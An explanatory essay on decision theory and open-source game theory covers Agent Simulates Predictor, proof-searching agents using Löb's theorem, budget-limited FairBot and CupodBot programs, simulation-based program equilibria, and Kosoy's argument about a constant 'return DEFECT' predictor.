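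Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote both the 2016 and 2025 papers, now say that the earlier one did not correctly state or prove a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. It concentrated on players who use Thompson sampling and don't know the game they are playing. The 2025 paper's set of strategies contains every computable strategy and a best reply to every reasonable prior over the set. Bayesian players with such priors who repeatedly play a known game converge to an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. Players who use Thompson sampling converge to one even when they don't know the game.

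The strategies are also *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce a series of approximations that converge to the right answer, but there is no general way to compute how close each one is. This is much better than being uncomputable, but an agent with a deadline can't rely on it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the 2025 solution as one for "decoupled" agents, which treat their own policy as separate from the world they predict.

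Even a complete solution would not imply cooperation, because two players who always defect are in a Nash equilibrium. In the 2019 exchange, Kosoy thought some kind of equilibrium was the reasonable thing to expect from good agents in general. Demski saw no reason not to also ask, at least among agents that use the same algorithm, for an outcome that nobody can improve on without making somebody else worse off. He knew of a strategy for repeated games with fixed payoffs that achieves this against copies of itself, but it learns slowly and other players can exploit it fairly easily.

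A weak predictor avoids the circularity because its hypotheses don't have to include anything like the agent, even though the agent's hypotheses must include the predictor. The predictor's hypotheses only have to cover the agent's choices. If the agent one-boxes every time, the predictor only needs to learn "it always one-boxes," even if the predictor could never follow the reasoning behind those choices.

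## A predictor that reads the agent's code but computes less than the agent

A predictor that reads the agent's source code may predict well even in the first round, when one that only watches the agent's choices has no evidence yet. With enough computing power, the code-reading predictor can run the code and see which choice comes out. If it has less computing power than the agent, it must reason *about* the code instead, much as a programmer can tell that a sorting program will put a million names in order without sorting them by hand. This works for many programs, but it can fail when the agent uses its extra computing power to work out the prediction.

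### Drescher's problem

The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP). The predictor in this problem relies on a high-level understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power rather than simulating the agent in detail. The agent can simulate the predictor in full.

Drescher posed the problem as a challenge to *updateless decision theory* (UDT). A UDT agent considers what would follow from each possible output of its decision procedure. It one-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem because the predictor foresees the procedure's output and fills the box if that output is one-boxing.

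In ASP, the agent can work out the prediction before it chooses. Suppose it finds that the box is full. It now gives "the box is full" a probability of 1, and conditioning on its own choice cannot change that:

P(full | one-boxing) = P(full | two-boxing) = 1

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whether the agent finds the box full or empty. Evidential reasoning now agrees with causal reasoning, because the agent's choice could only have been evidence about the box's contents, which the agent already knows.

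The predictor can foresee this without a simulation. It knows that the agent runs UDT and will compute the prediction, so it concludes by the same argument that the agent will two-box, and it leaves the box empty. The agent's simulation accurately shows this prediction, and the agent two-boxes and collects $1,000. The same predictor could easily have read a program that always one-boxes, and that program would have earned $1,000,000.

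The early formal versions of UDT don't escape this problem, even though UDT was designed to ignore some of what an agent finds out. If both boxes are transparent, for example, a UDT agent can one-box while looking at the full box, because a policy of doing so gets the box filled. Simulating the predictor seems no different from looking into the box, but these early versions chose by proof and had no way to ignore a theorem as they could an observation. To one-box, they needed a proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to predict one-boxing. That proof would have to rely on the agent's using only a small fraction of its computing power, and the agent had no such fact about itself to rely on.

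### Agents that choose by proof

Let A be the agent's program, which returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, and let U be a program that computes the payoff. The agent has the source code of both. It searches for theorems of the form "if A returns 1, then U returns 1,000,000" and takes the act with the highest proven payoff.

Such theorems can mislead because, in logic, a statement of the form "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. An agent that could prove it will two-box could therefore prove both "if I one-box, I get nothing" and "if I one-box, I get a trillion dollars".

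One remedy goes by the name of "playing chicken with the universe". Before anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will *not* take some act, and if it finds one, it takes that act immediately. Provided that the axioms prove only truths, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make it false. The agent then chooses in three steps:

1. If there is a proof that A does not return some act, return that act.
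2. For each act, find a payoff that provably follows from it.
3. Return the act with the highest payoff.

Against a predictor that runs a copy of A, this agent one-boxes. The code of U alone is enough to prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. A proof of any other payoff for one-boxing would conflict with the first, and the two together would prove that A does not return 1, which the first step has ruled out. (The agent needs a *halting oracle* for this, an imaginary device that can report whether a search would ever end, and so whether a proof exists.)

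Vladimir Slepnev used proof-searching programs to make Drescher's problem precise in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). His agent examines every proof up to a large maximum length, while his predictor examines only much shorter ones. To compensate, the predictor has an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent.

Let X be the amount in the opaque box. The predictor reasons that the agent has time to run it and will therefore prove the value of X. The agent will then prove that one-boxing yields X and two-boxing yields X + 1,000. It could prefer one-boxing only if it also proved a higher payoff for one-boxing, but acting on that proof would expose a contradiction in its proof system, which the extra axiom excludes. The agent therefore two-boxes for every X, so the predictor sets X to zero.

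### Peano Arithmetic and ZFC

Slepnev's predictor has less computing power than the agent but an advantage in its axioms. In two later cases, the agent and the predictor swap these advantages. The cases use Peano Arithmetic (PA), the axioms for arithmetic that FairBot uses, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for nearly all of mathematics. ZFC is much stronger than PA and proves that PA is *sound*, meaning that all of PA's theorems are true. PA cannot prove the soundness of ZFC, or even its own, because, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* notes, a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems.

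In both cases, the predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes, and stops at the first one it finds. It fills the box only if it has proved that the agent one-boxes. The agent looks for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, and then $0. It takes the act in the first proof it finds, and two-boxes if it finds no proof.

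Both cases depend on the following lemma. Suppose ZFC has a short proof that a program A stops within a stated number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that

A returns 1 if and only if PA proves that A returns 1.

If PA proves that A returns 1, then A does return 1, because ZFC proves PA sound. Conversely, if A returns 1, the complete record of its run can be written out as a proof in PA. This record may be enormous, since it tracks the contents of the program's memory at every step. But the ZFC proof only needs to show that the record exists, which takes a general argument about programs that stop, plus enough digits to state the number of steps.

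### When the agent trusts the predictor

Let the predictor search all proofs in PA, however long, and let the agent search proofs in ZFC up to length *N*, where *N* is large enough to include the short proofs just described. The predictor now has more computing power than the agent but weaker axioms.

The agent's program is certain to stop, so the lemma applies to it. Within its limit, the agent can prove two things:

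- If it one-boxes, PA proves that it does. The predictor finds the proof and fills the box, so the payoff is $1,000,000.
- If it two-boxes, PA does not prove that it one-boxes. The predictor leaves the box empty, so the payoff is $1,000.

The agent first looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. If it found a proof that two-boxing does, it would two-box, and ZFC could prove that it does by tracing the run. ZFC also proves that two-boxing yields $1,000, so ZFC would be inconsistent. The same argument rules out proofs that one-boxing yields $1,001,000 or that two-boxing yields $1,000,000. So if ZFC is consistent, the first proof the agent finds is that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and it one-boxes. Its run is finite, so PA proves that it one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box.

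The agent succeeds here by proving only that the prediction will match its action, without working out what the prediction is. This leaves the contents of the box dependent on its choice.

### When the agent simulates the predictor

Now let the predictor search proofs in ZFC up to length *N*, and let the agent search all proofs in PA. The predictor then computes less than the agent but uses stronger axioms.

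This time the predictor's program is certain to stop, so the lemma applies to it. ZFC proves that, whatever the predictor outputs, PA proves that the predictor gives that output. The agent searches all PA proofs, so it will find this one. The predictor can therefore argue in ZFC as follows.

Suppose the box is full. Then PA proves that it is full and that two-boxing therefore yields $1,001,000. The agent looks for a proof of this payoff first, so it finds one and two-boxes. It can't instead find a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000, because it would then one-box and receive $1,000,000, which would make a theorem of PA false.

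Suppose instead that the box is empty. The agent finds no proof in its searches for $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, because it would act on any such proof and the theorem would turn out false. PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000, so the agent finds that proof in its next search and two-boxes.

The agent two-boxes either way. All this has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor finds a proof that the agent two-boxes and leaves the box empty.

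| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length *N* | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to length *N* | All PA proofs | Two-boxing | $1,000 |

The predictor is right in both cases, so its accuracy does not explain the difference between them. The predictor that leaves the box empty has less computing power than the agent but stronger axioms, and the one that fills it has more computing power but weaker axioms. Calling one of them weaker doesn't explain the difference either, because each is weaker in one respect and stronger in the other.

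The agent that two-boxes proves that one-boxing yields $0, and has no proof that it would yield $1,000,000. One could defend its choice on the grounds that PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that its predictor reasons correctly and perhaps shouldn't rely on it. But an agent that was merely unsure about its predictor could not prove what one-boxing yields.

Stronger axioms wouldn't help the agent either. Suppose the agent could search all proofs in a sound system strong enough to prove ZFC sound. If the box were full, the predictor would have a proof in ZFC that the agent one-boxes. But the agent would run the predictor, prove that the box is full, and two-box, so ZFC would have proved a falsehood, contradicting its soundness. The box must therefore be empty, and the agent two-boxes again even though it can now prove that the predictor makes no false predictions.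 The agent does badly because it can finish simulating the predictor and its decision rule acts on the result.

*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits its idea to Jessica Taylor, removes the limits on proof length. The side with ZFC gets a halting oracle, so it can search every proof in ZFC. The other side gets PA together with every true statement of the form "this holds for every number", where a finite calculation can check each number. (The consistency of PA is such a statement, since it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction.) To search for proofs from these axioms, this side needs a more powerful oracle that can answer questions about programs that use a halting oracle. As before, the agent one-boxes when it has ZFC and two-boxes when the predictor has ZFC. Removing the limits makes the mathematics cleaner and shows that the failure doesn't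 depend on where one sets them.

### Why a learning agent two-boxes

The agents above face the predictor once and know its source code. Kosoy's learning agent, which faces the predictor over many rounds, also ends up two-boxing if the predictor reads the agent's code and ignores the agent's choices.

If the agent tries one-boxing in round 10, its code doesn't change, so the choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box in that round or in round 11. The agent learns only that it gave up $1,000. A predictor that understands the learning algorithm can foresee that the agent will settle on two-boxing, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent earns $1,000 a round. More patience doesn't help, because one-boxing produces no later reward.

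Being able to compute the predictor doesn't help the agent either. The agent's prior may include the predictor's exact program, as it did with the *k*-round predictor, and the agent may forecast the content of every box correctly. But the agent could learn from its model of the *k*-round predictor how to get the box filled, whereas it can learn only whether the box is full from its model of the code-reading predictor.

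For a learning agent to one-box, its prior must include a predictor, and the predictions must respond to something the agent does while it is learning. A designer who knew that a predictor would read the code could write a program that one-boxes, but the program can't change what the predictor has already read. Kosoy doubted that this setup was a fair test of an agent, at least when a logical inductor makes the prediction.

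### Diagonalising

Diagonalising, or doing the opposite of what was predicted, is one of four policies open to an agent that can compute the prediction:

| Agent's policy | Predictions that would be correct | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One-boxing | $1,000,000 if the predictor is right |
| Always two-box | Two-boxing | $1,000 if the predictor is right |
| Do what was predicted | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
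| Do the opposite | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The agent in Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) always two-boxes rather than diagonalising (doing the opposite of whatever is predicted), so the only correct prediction is that it will two-box. If an agent instead does whatever the predictor predicts, both predictions would be correct, and which one the predictor outputs may depend on an incidental detail, such as the order in which it searches for proofs.

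A diagonaliser always proves the predictor wrong, but it may not gain much by doing so. It gets $1,001,000 when the predictor expects it to one-box and nothing when the predictor expects it to two-box. If the predictor expects one-boxing with probability *y*, the diagonaliser's expected payoff is *y* × $1,001,000. This beats the $1,000,000 that a predictable one-boxer reliably gets only if *y* is greater than 1000/1001, or about 99.9%.

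A diagonaliser earns $0, the lowest possible payoff, against the predictor that searches ZFC. If the predictor proved that the diagonaliser one-boxes, it would fill the box and the diagonaliser would two-box. If it proved that the diagonaliser two-boxes, it would leave the box empty and the diagonaliser would one-box. A sound system can prove neither, so the predictor finds no proof and leaves the box empty, and the diagonaliser takes only that box. If the predictor filled the box whenever it found no proof, the same program would take both boxes and earn $1,001,000.

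Kosoy objected to ASP, arguing that we can't assume a much weaker predictor is right when the agent can diagonalise. Demski replied that the agent has no particular reason to diagonalise. If so, the predictor has no reason to expect it to.

Demski is right that a predictor can have much less computing power than the agent and still be accurate. The ZFC predictor correctly predicts the choice of an agent that can search every proof in PA, and even a very weak predictor can be right about a powerful agent whose program always one-boxes. The ability to falsify a prediction makes an agent unpredictable only if the agent uses it.

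However, his claim about motive holds for whole policies, not for every choice. Once an agent has computed the prediction, it can gain $1,000 by falsifying it if the box is full, or by confirming it if the box is empty. The agent in ASP follows both incentives, which is why it can't get the million. To do better, it must either one-box when it knows the box is full or choose before it finds out.

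The motive to diagonalise also depends on the payoffs. In *Death in Damascus*, the traveller survives only if Death's prediction is wrong, so he has a strong reason to diagonalise if he can. Demski's reply would not work there. A predictable agent can do well in Newcomb's problem because the predictor puts a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicts one-boxing.

### Attempts to make the agent stop thinking

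A person faced with ASP (Agent Simulates Predictor) might decide not to simulate the predictor. One could write a program that does this, but a decision theory should reach the right choice without a special instruction for each problem. The early formal versions of UDT gave an agent no general way to stop computing.

Suppose the agent proved that any choice based on a very long proof earns at most $1,000. That would be a good reason to rely on a shorter proof, but those versions of the agent had no step for acting on that reason. An agent whose decision rule let it ignore the long proof wouldn't have to avoid finding it.

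Vladimir Nesov suggested using diagonalisation to stop the agent from learning the prediction too early. For a small number of steps, the agent looks for a proof of what the predictor will output, and if it finds one, it acts to make the proof's conclusion false. This keeps the output unpredictable during those steps, but the agent may still be able to prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor will predict one-boxing. It can then act on that proof without running the predictor to the end.

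One objection to Nesov's proposal was that an agent that examines all proofs up to some great length will eventually reach the one that simulates the predictor, whatever it did at the start. Nesov answered that the agent decides before it gets that far. This assumes that the conditional statement has a proof short enough for the agent to find early, and that the predictor can follow the agent's reasoning up to that point within its own limits.

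In Alex Mennen's approach, the agent also decides early, committing to one-boxing while its reasoning is still simple enough for the predictor to follow. The agent can finish simulating the predictor afterwards, because the predictor only needs to establish that the agent's later computation won't change its choice.

A harder version of ASP requires the agent to output a complete simulation of the predictor before it states its choice, and pays nothing if the simulation is wrong. At first the agent can't prove that any output is worth more than zero, so it seems to have no reason to commit to one. Mennen thought the algorithm could handle this by treating its output as separate pieces and deciding the one-boxing piece first. It would need a rule of thumb for finding the right pieces, and it might also have to trust that it will produce the correct simulation later.

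Mennen's approach has a more serious difficulty when the predictor's axioms are stronger than the agent's. The agent then assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it can't prove, and compares the expected payoff given each choice. But it may treat its own two-boxing as evidence that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. If they are, the predictor might have "proved" one-boxing and filled the box, so two-boxing could look attractive. Mennen had no proof that the agent would avoid this mistake. He came to think the agent would behave sensibly only if it didn't trust itself too much, which would be disastrous in problems where an agent makes a series of decisions and has to rely on its later ones.

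In another version, the agent can't decide before simulating the predictor, because the rules of the problem are encrypted and the completed simulation is the key. The agent doesn't know what it is choosing between until it has computed the prediction. Mennen suggested that the agent could use the simulation to read the rules and then ignore it when choosing. The predictor could assume that the agent will decrypt the rules correctly, and analyse only what it does next. But Mennen had no good answer as to what general principle would lead an agent to disregard something it had already worked out.

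## A predictor that searches for proofs on a shrinking budget

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor that leaves the box empty examines proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. Varying that length gives a family of predictors that use the same rule and axioms and differ only in how much they may compute. FairBot(*k*), where the *budget* *k* is a whole number, reads its opponent's source code and checks every string of at most *k* symbols. It cooperates if one of them is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot(*k*), and defects otherwise. In Newcomb's problem, cooperating again means filling the opaque box.

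The original FairBot has no limit on proof length, so it would search forever if no proof existed. FairBot(*k*) always stops because there are only finitely many strings of at most *k* symbols to check.

### Löb's theorem

It isn't obvious that a FairBot could predict another FairBot, even with an unlimited budget. Each cooperates only after proving that the other does, so each proof seems to depend on the other. A program could avoid this problem by cooperating only with exact copies of its own source code, but it would then defect against a copy of itself with different formatting, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*.

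Barasz and colleagues showed that two FairBots do cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ stand for the arithmetical statement "Peano Arithmetic (PA) contains a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □φ → φ (if PA proves φ, then φ is true) only when it can also prove φ itself. If φ is a contradiction, this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

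Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. If PA proves A, the second FairBot eventually finds the proof and cooperates, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A. PA can prove both implications from the source code. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each half, so PA also proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The programs need not be identical, so the argument also covers two FairBots written in different programming languages.

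The programs cooperate here because they search for proofs of cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, compare FairBot(*k*) with its mirror image, CupodBot(*k*), which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. When *k* is large, two CupodBots defect against each other even though each cooperates by default. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with C and D exchanged.

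The same reasoning applies in Newcomb's problem to an agent that does whatever was predicted. If the agent one-boxes exactly when it proves that the box is full, and the predictor is an unlimited FairBot, Löb's theorem implies that the agent one-boxes and gets the million.

### Critch's bounded version

Löb's theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof, so it doesn't tell us whether FairBot(*k*) can find one within its budget. Andrew Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version that does. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most *k* symbols, and let φ[*k*] be a statement about the number *k*. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the theorem is:

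If the proof system proves that □ₖφ[*k*] → φ[*k*] for every *k* above some number, then there is a threshold *k̂* such that φ[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* symbols for every *k* above *k̂*.

To apply it, let φ[*k*] be "FairBot(*k*) cooperates with FairBot(*k*)". If this statement has a proof of at most *k* symbols, FairBot(*k*) finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds at every *k*. Two copies therefore cooperate when *k* is above the threshold.

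The argument uses a second, much smaller budget *g*(*k*), such as the square of the logarithm of *k*.

1. For each *k*, construct a self-referential sentence G[*k*] that is provably equivalent to "if G[*k*] has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) symbols, then φ[*k*]".
2. Suppose that G[*k*] has such a proof. The system can then check that proof, and so prove that it exists.
3. Combining the proof of G[*k*] with the proof from step 2 gives a proof of φ[*k*]. If *k* is large enough, this fits within *k* symbols.
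4. By the theorem's condition, φ[*k*] is then true. The system has now shown that if G[*k*] has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) symbols, then φ[*k*]. That statement is equivalent to G[*k*], so the system has proved G[*k*].
5. Steps 1 to 4 form a single proof that covers every large *k*. To apply it to a particular *k*, one only has to write *k* down, which takes about log *k* digits. For large *k*, the result fits within *g*(*k*) symbols. G[*k*] therefore has the short proof that step 2 supposed, and by step 3, φ[*k*] has a proof within the budget.

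The threshold comes from steps 3 and 5, where a proof has to fit into a limited space. Below the threshold, the argument does not apply. The two programs defect if no short enough proof exists.

Nobody knows how large the threshold is, and Levine lists this as an open problem. Critch assumed that checking a proof of *n* symbols inside the system takes a number of symbols proportional to *n*. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a theorem for a particular proof system, which they checked with the proof software Lean, but the theorem's bound on the number of symbols grows like *n*¹⁶. If *g*(*k*) is (log₂ *k*)², the bound for step 2 is then roughly (log₂ *k*)³². Ignoring constants, that falls below *k* only when *k* exceeds 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The real threshold may be far lower, since this is only an upper bound. As a first step, Levine suggests programming the search for two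 simple agents in a weak proof system and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

### Lowering the budget

The effect of a smaller budget is easiest to see with opponents that ignore their input and either always cooperate or always defect. For an opponent X that always cooperates, let ℓ(X) be the number of symbols in the shortest proof that it does. FairBot(*k*) recognises X as cooperative exactly when ℓ(X) is at most *k*.

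(Strictly, FairBot(*k*) looks for a proof that X cooperates with FairBot(*k*), and that statement contains the number *k*. Writing a larger *k* can take a few more symbols. Searching for "X always cooperates" instead removes this complication.)

Any proof that fits a smaller budget also fits a larger one, so lowering *k* can make FairBot(*k*) stop recognising some of these opponents but never makes it recognise new ones. Infinitely many programs always cooperate, but FairBot(*k*) recognises only finitely many of them at any budget, because there are only finitely many proofs of at most *k* symbols.

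The simplest of these opponents is CooperateBot, which cooperates without doing any calculation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that FairBot(*k*) cooperates with it once *k* is large enough, though their proof doesn't give the threshold. Below that threshold, FairBot(*k*) defects even against CooperateBot. FairBot(*k*) never cooperates with DefectBot, whatever the budget.

The following example uses invented proof lengths. Suppose that the shortest proof of cooperation takes 300 symbols for CooperateBot, 4,000 for a program that cooperates if 101 is prime, and 40,000 for a program that sorts a thousand names and cooperates if the result is in order. Suppose also that two copies of FairBot(*k*) cooperate only when *k* is at least 250,000. FairBot(*k*) then plays as follows:

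| *k* | Its own copy | Sorting program | Prime-testing program | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | C | C | C | C | D |
| 100,000 | D | C | C | C | D |
| 10,000 | D | D | C | C | D |
| 1,000 | D | D | D | C | D |
| 100 | D | D | D | D | D |
| 0 | D | D | D | D | D |

At *k* = 0 there are no proofs to search, so FairBot(0) computes the same function as a program that always defects. Restricting FairBot's computing power is enough to produce this limit. At every positive budget, it runs the same search and cooperates if it finds a proof.

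The predictor's output can become constant well before *k* reaches zero. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves. If every statement of the form "X cooperates with FairBot(*k*)" has at least 80 symbols, FairBot(79) defects against every opponent. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, it still examines more than 10¹⁰² strings before defecting. Counting its computing steps therefore wouldn't reveal that it is no better than a predictor that does nothing.

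Accuracy wouldn't capture every effect of a smaller budget either. As the budget falls, FairBot(*k*) makes more mistakes about CooperateBot and the other unconditional cooperators. It stays right about its own copy, because both cooperate above the threshold and both defect below it, but their payoffs fall when the budget drops below the threshold.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may not know the predictor's budget *k*. If the shortest proof that the agent one-boxes has ℓ symbols, the agent gets the million with the probability that *k* is at least ℓ. As with the original FairBot, any probability above 0.001 is enough for an evidential reasoner to one-box. An agent that could choose its own program would do best with one whose one-boxing can be proved in few symbols, because a program that reaches the same choice by a long and intricate calculation might leave the box empty.

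### Opponents that read the predictor's code

The set of recognised opponents may not shrink steadily as the budget falls if opponents can respond to the budget. For example, a program could read *k* in FairBot(*k*)'s source code and cooperate only if *k* is below 1,000. FairBot(900) might prove that this program cooperates with it, but FairBot(2,000) would correctly defect, because the program defects against it.

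An opponent's budget can also grow along with the predictor's. CupodBot(*k*) cooperates with FairBot(*k*) at every *k*, yet FairBot(*k*) never finds a proof of this, so it defects. Duclaux and colleagues show why by swapping C and D throughout a proof. In their system, the swap turns any proof that CupodBot(*k*) cooperates with FairBot(*k*) into an equally long proof that FairBot(*k*) defects against CupodBot(*k*). If the first proof fitted within the budget, CupodBot(*k*) would find the second and defect, making the first proof's conclusion false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof within the budget. CupodBot(*k*) cooperates because it finds no proof that FairBot(*k*) defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, had left this outcome open.

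FairBot would predict CupodBot correctly if it had a much larger budget than CupodBot, because a complete record of CupodBot's search would then fit within FairBot's budget and could serve as a proof of what CupodBot does. Increasing both budgets equally doesn't help.

A more general difficulty is that proving that a search finds nothing may take more symbols than the search allows. Consider a program that looks for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. The program therefore defects, but any proof that it does must be longer than *k* symbols, so a proof within the budget can't always show what a program does after its search fails.

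Some agents one-box only because they searched for a reason to two-box and found none. To predict such an agent, FairBot(*k*) must prove that the agent's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues could not determine whether FairBot(*k*) recognises one opponent of this kind. If it did, the proof system could prove in about *k* symbols that no proof of a contradiction is about *k* symbols or shorter, and whether a system can do this is an open question. In the earlier cases, which had no limits on proof length, a predictor could move to stronger axioms to prove that a search fails, but here the axioms are fixed and the only remedy is a larger budget.

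### Predicting by simulation

A predictor can run its opponent's code instead of looking for proofs about it. Two programs that simply ran each other would never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent with its own source code as the input and copies the opponent's move.

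When two copies meet, each starts a chain of simulations that ends when some program in the chain cooperates immediately. Each earlier program then copies the move of the program it simulated, so the original two programs both cooperate with probability 1. A chain contains 1/ε programs on average, or 100 if ε is 0.01. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

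The ε-grounded FairBot needs no threshold to cooperate with its copy, but it also cooperates with probability ε against a program that always defects. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the game, that program gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. Cooperating gets 2, so defecting does worse if ε is below one half.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, argue that simulation is more practical than proof. If the opponent is a large neural network, for example, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output. Simulation also treats programs that behave identically alike, whereas FairBot(*k*) may find a proof that one program cooperates but miss the longer proof needed for another that behaves the same way.

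Raising ε makes the ε-grounded FairBot simulate its opponent less often. It then cooperates with defectors more often, and at ε = 1 it cooperates with everybody without simulating anyone. At that limit it is a constant program, like FairBot(0), but with the opposite output. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer would always get the million from a predictor that works this way, and a two-boxer would get it with probability ε. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff as long as ε is below 0.999.

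A limit on the number of nested simulations has a different effect. Suppose that the program may use at most *m* levels, and that it defects if it needs another. Against its copy, it then cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^(*m* + 1). At ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Levels allowed | Probability of cooperating with its copy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 63.8% |
| 10 | 10.5% |
| 0 | 1% |

Cooperation declines gradually here, whereas two copies of FairBot(*k*) stop cooperating abruptly. With no levels left, the program treats everybody alike and nearly always defects. If it cooperated when it ran out of levels, it would instead become a program that always cooperates. FairBot's limit also depends on its default. CupodBot(0), which cooperates by default, always cooperates.

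A simulating predictor with much less computing power than the agent may have to use its default before the agent's program finishes, even when a short proof would show what the agent will do. In the example with 80-symbol statements, a simulator would have to wait while FairBot(10) examined more than ten trillion strings, but a few lines of reasoning show that it will defect.

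## A one-line program that always predicts defection

With no budget for proofs, FairBot computes the same function as a program that always defects. Kosoy gave a more direct example in the comments on Finnveden's post, a "predictor" that consists of the single line `return DEFECT` with the comment "I am defecting only because I know you will defect." The computer ignores comments, so this one has no effect on what the program does. Kosoy had first told this as a joke, but she called it half-serious.

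In Newcomb's problem, the program leaves the opaque box empty for everybody. One-boxing against it earns nothing, and two-boxing earns $1,000.

### Kosoy's argument step by step

Kosoy was attacking the idea that a good agent ought to get the million in Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP). She made the point in a few sentences. Spelled out, it seems to need these steps:

1. An agent that two-boxes in ASP and gets $1,000 has gone wrong somewhere, because the predictor left the box empty only on foreseeing that the agent would two-box.
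2. This stays true however weak the predictor is. Taking away a little of its computing power never turns the agent's mistake into a sensible choice.
3. Taking away enough computing power leaves a program that gives everyone the same output, such as `return DEFECT`.
4. An agent that two-boxes against `return DEFECT` has therefore gone wrong too.
5. But it hasn't. The box is empty whatever the agent is like, so the agent may as well take the $1,000.

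At least one of the first three steps must be wrong. Kosoy drops step 1 because she was never convinced that ASP is a "fair" problem, or that failing it counts against an agent. She also suspected that the absurdity might appear before the limit, with predictors that still do a little computation.

Step 3 is true of some ways of weakening a predictor but not others. Lowering a predictor's accuracy produces a coin flip instead of a constant, and CupodBot with no budget always cooperates. The argument works with either constant, because against `return COOPERATE` the opaque box is always full and two-boxing is again worth $1,000 more.

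### Why a good record doesn't help

The one-line program can have a perfect record without examining any agent. Any agent that wants money and can read the program will two-box, so the program could face thousands of such agents without making an error. The same agents would also two-box against `return COOPERATE`, which, also without examining them, would be wrong about every one. The two records differ only because the programmers chose different outputs.

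Newcomb's problem usually comes with a long history of correct predictions, but how much that history shows depends on what the earlier players chose. Suppose the predictor has been right 300 times out of 300, and all 300 players two-boxed. A real predictor with 99% accuracy would have about a 5% chance of such a run (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049), while the one-line program would be certain to produce it. The record is evidence for the one-line program over the real predictor by a factor of about 20 to 1.

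The newcomer needs to know what some one-boxers found in order to tell whether the predictor is `return DEFECT`. If even one of them found a million, it isn't. Each one-boxer who found an empty box makes the odds that it is 100 times higher.

In ASP, however, there may be no one-boxers. If every player simulates the predictor and then takes whatever pays most, they all two-box, the box is empty every time, and the predictor is always right. The one-line program would have the same record. Telling the two apart requires running them on an agent outside this population, such as a program that always one-boxes.

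### Telling a predictor from a constant

That suggests an obvious test: put in a different agent and see whether the output changes. It never does for `return DEFECT`.

The test is too easy to pass. A program we can call the parity program counts the characters in the agent's source code and fills the box if the number is even. It passes because its output changes from agent to agent, even though the length of an agent's code has nothing to do with how many boxes the agent takes.

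People have entered fairly similar programs in tournaments. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for open-source programs. Many entrants used a program that cooperated if the opponent's code contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you" and otherwise defected. Filan doubted that this makes sense if you think about it hard, but said that such tricks can be better than nothing when a program can't do much computation on its opponent. The string is some evidence of cooperation if most people who include it mean it, but anyone can paste it into a program that defects. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor only checked for a string like this, a two-boxer who included it would collect $1,001,000.

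Sorting agents into more classes does not make a program a real predictor. The one-line program puts every agent in one class, and the parity program uses two. A program could divide each agent's character count by 1,000 and sort agents by the remainder, which would give a thousand classes but no information about anybody's choice. An infallible predictor needs only two classes, one-boxers and two-boxers.

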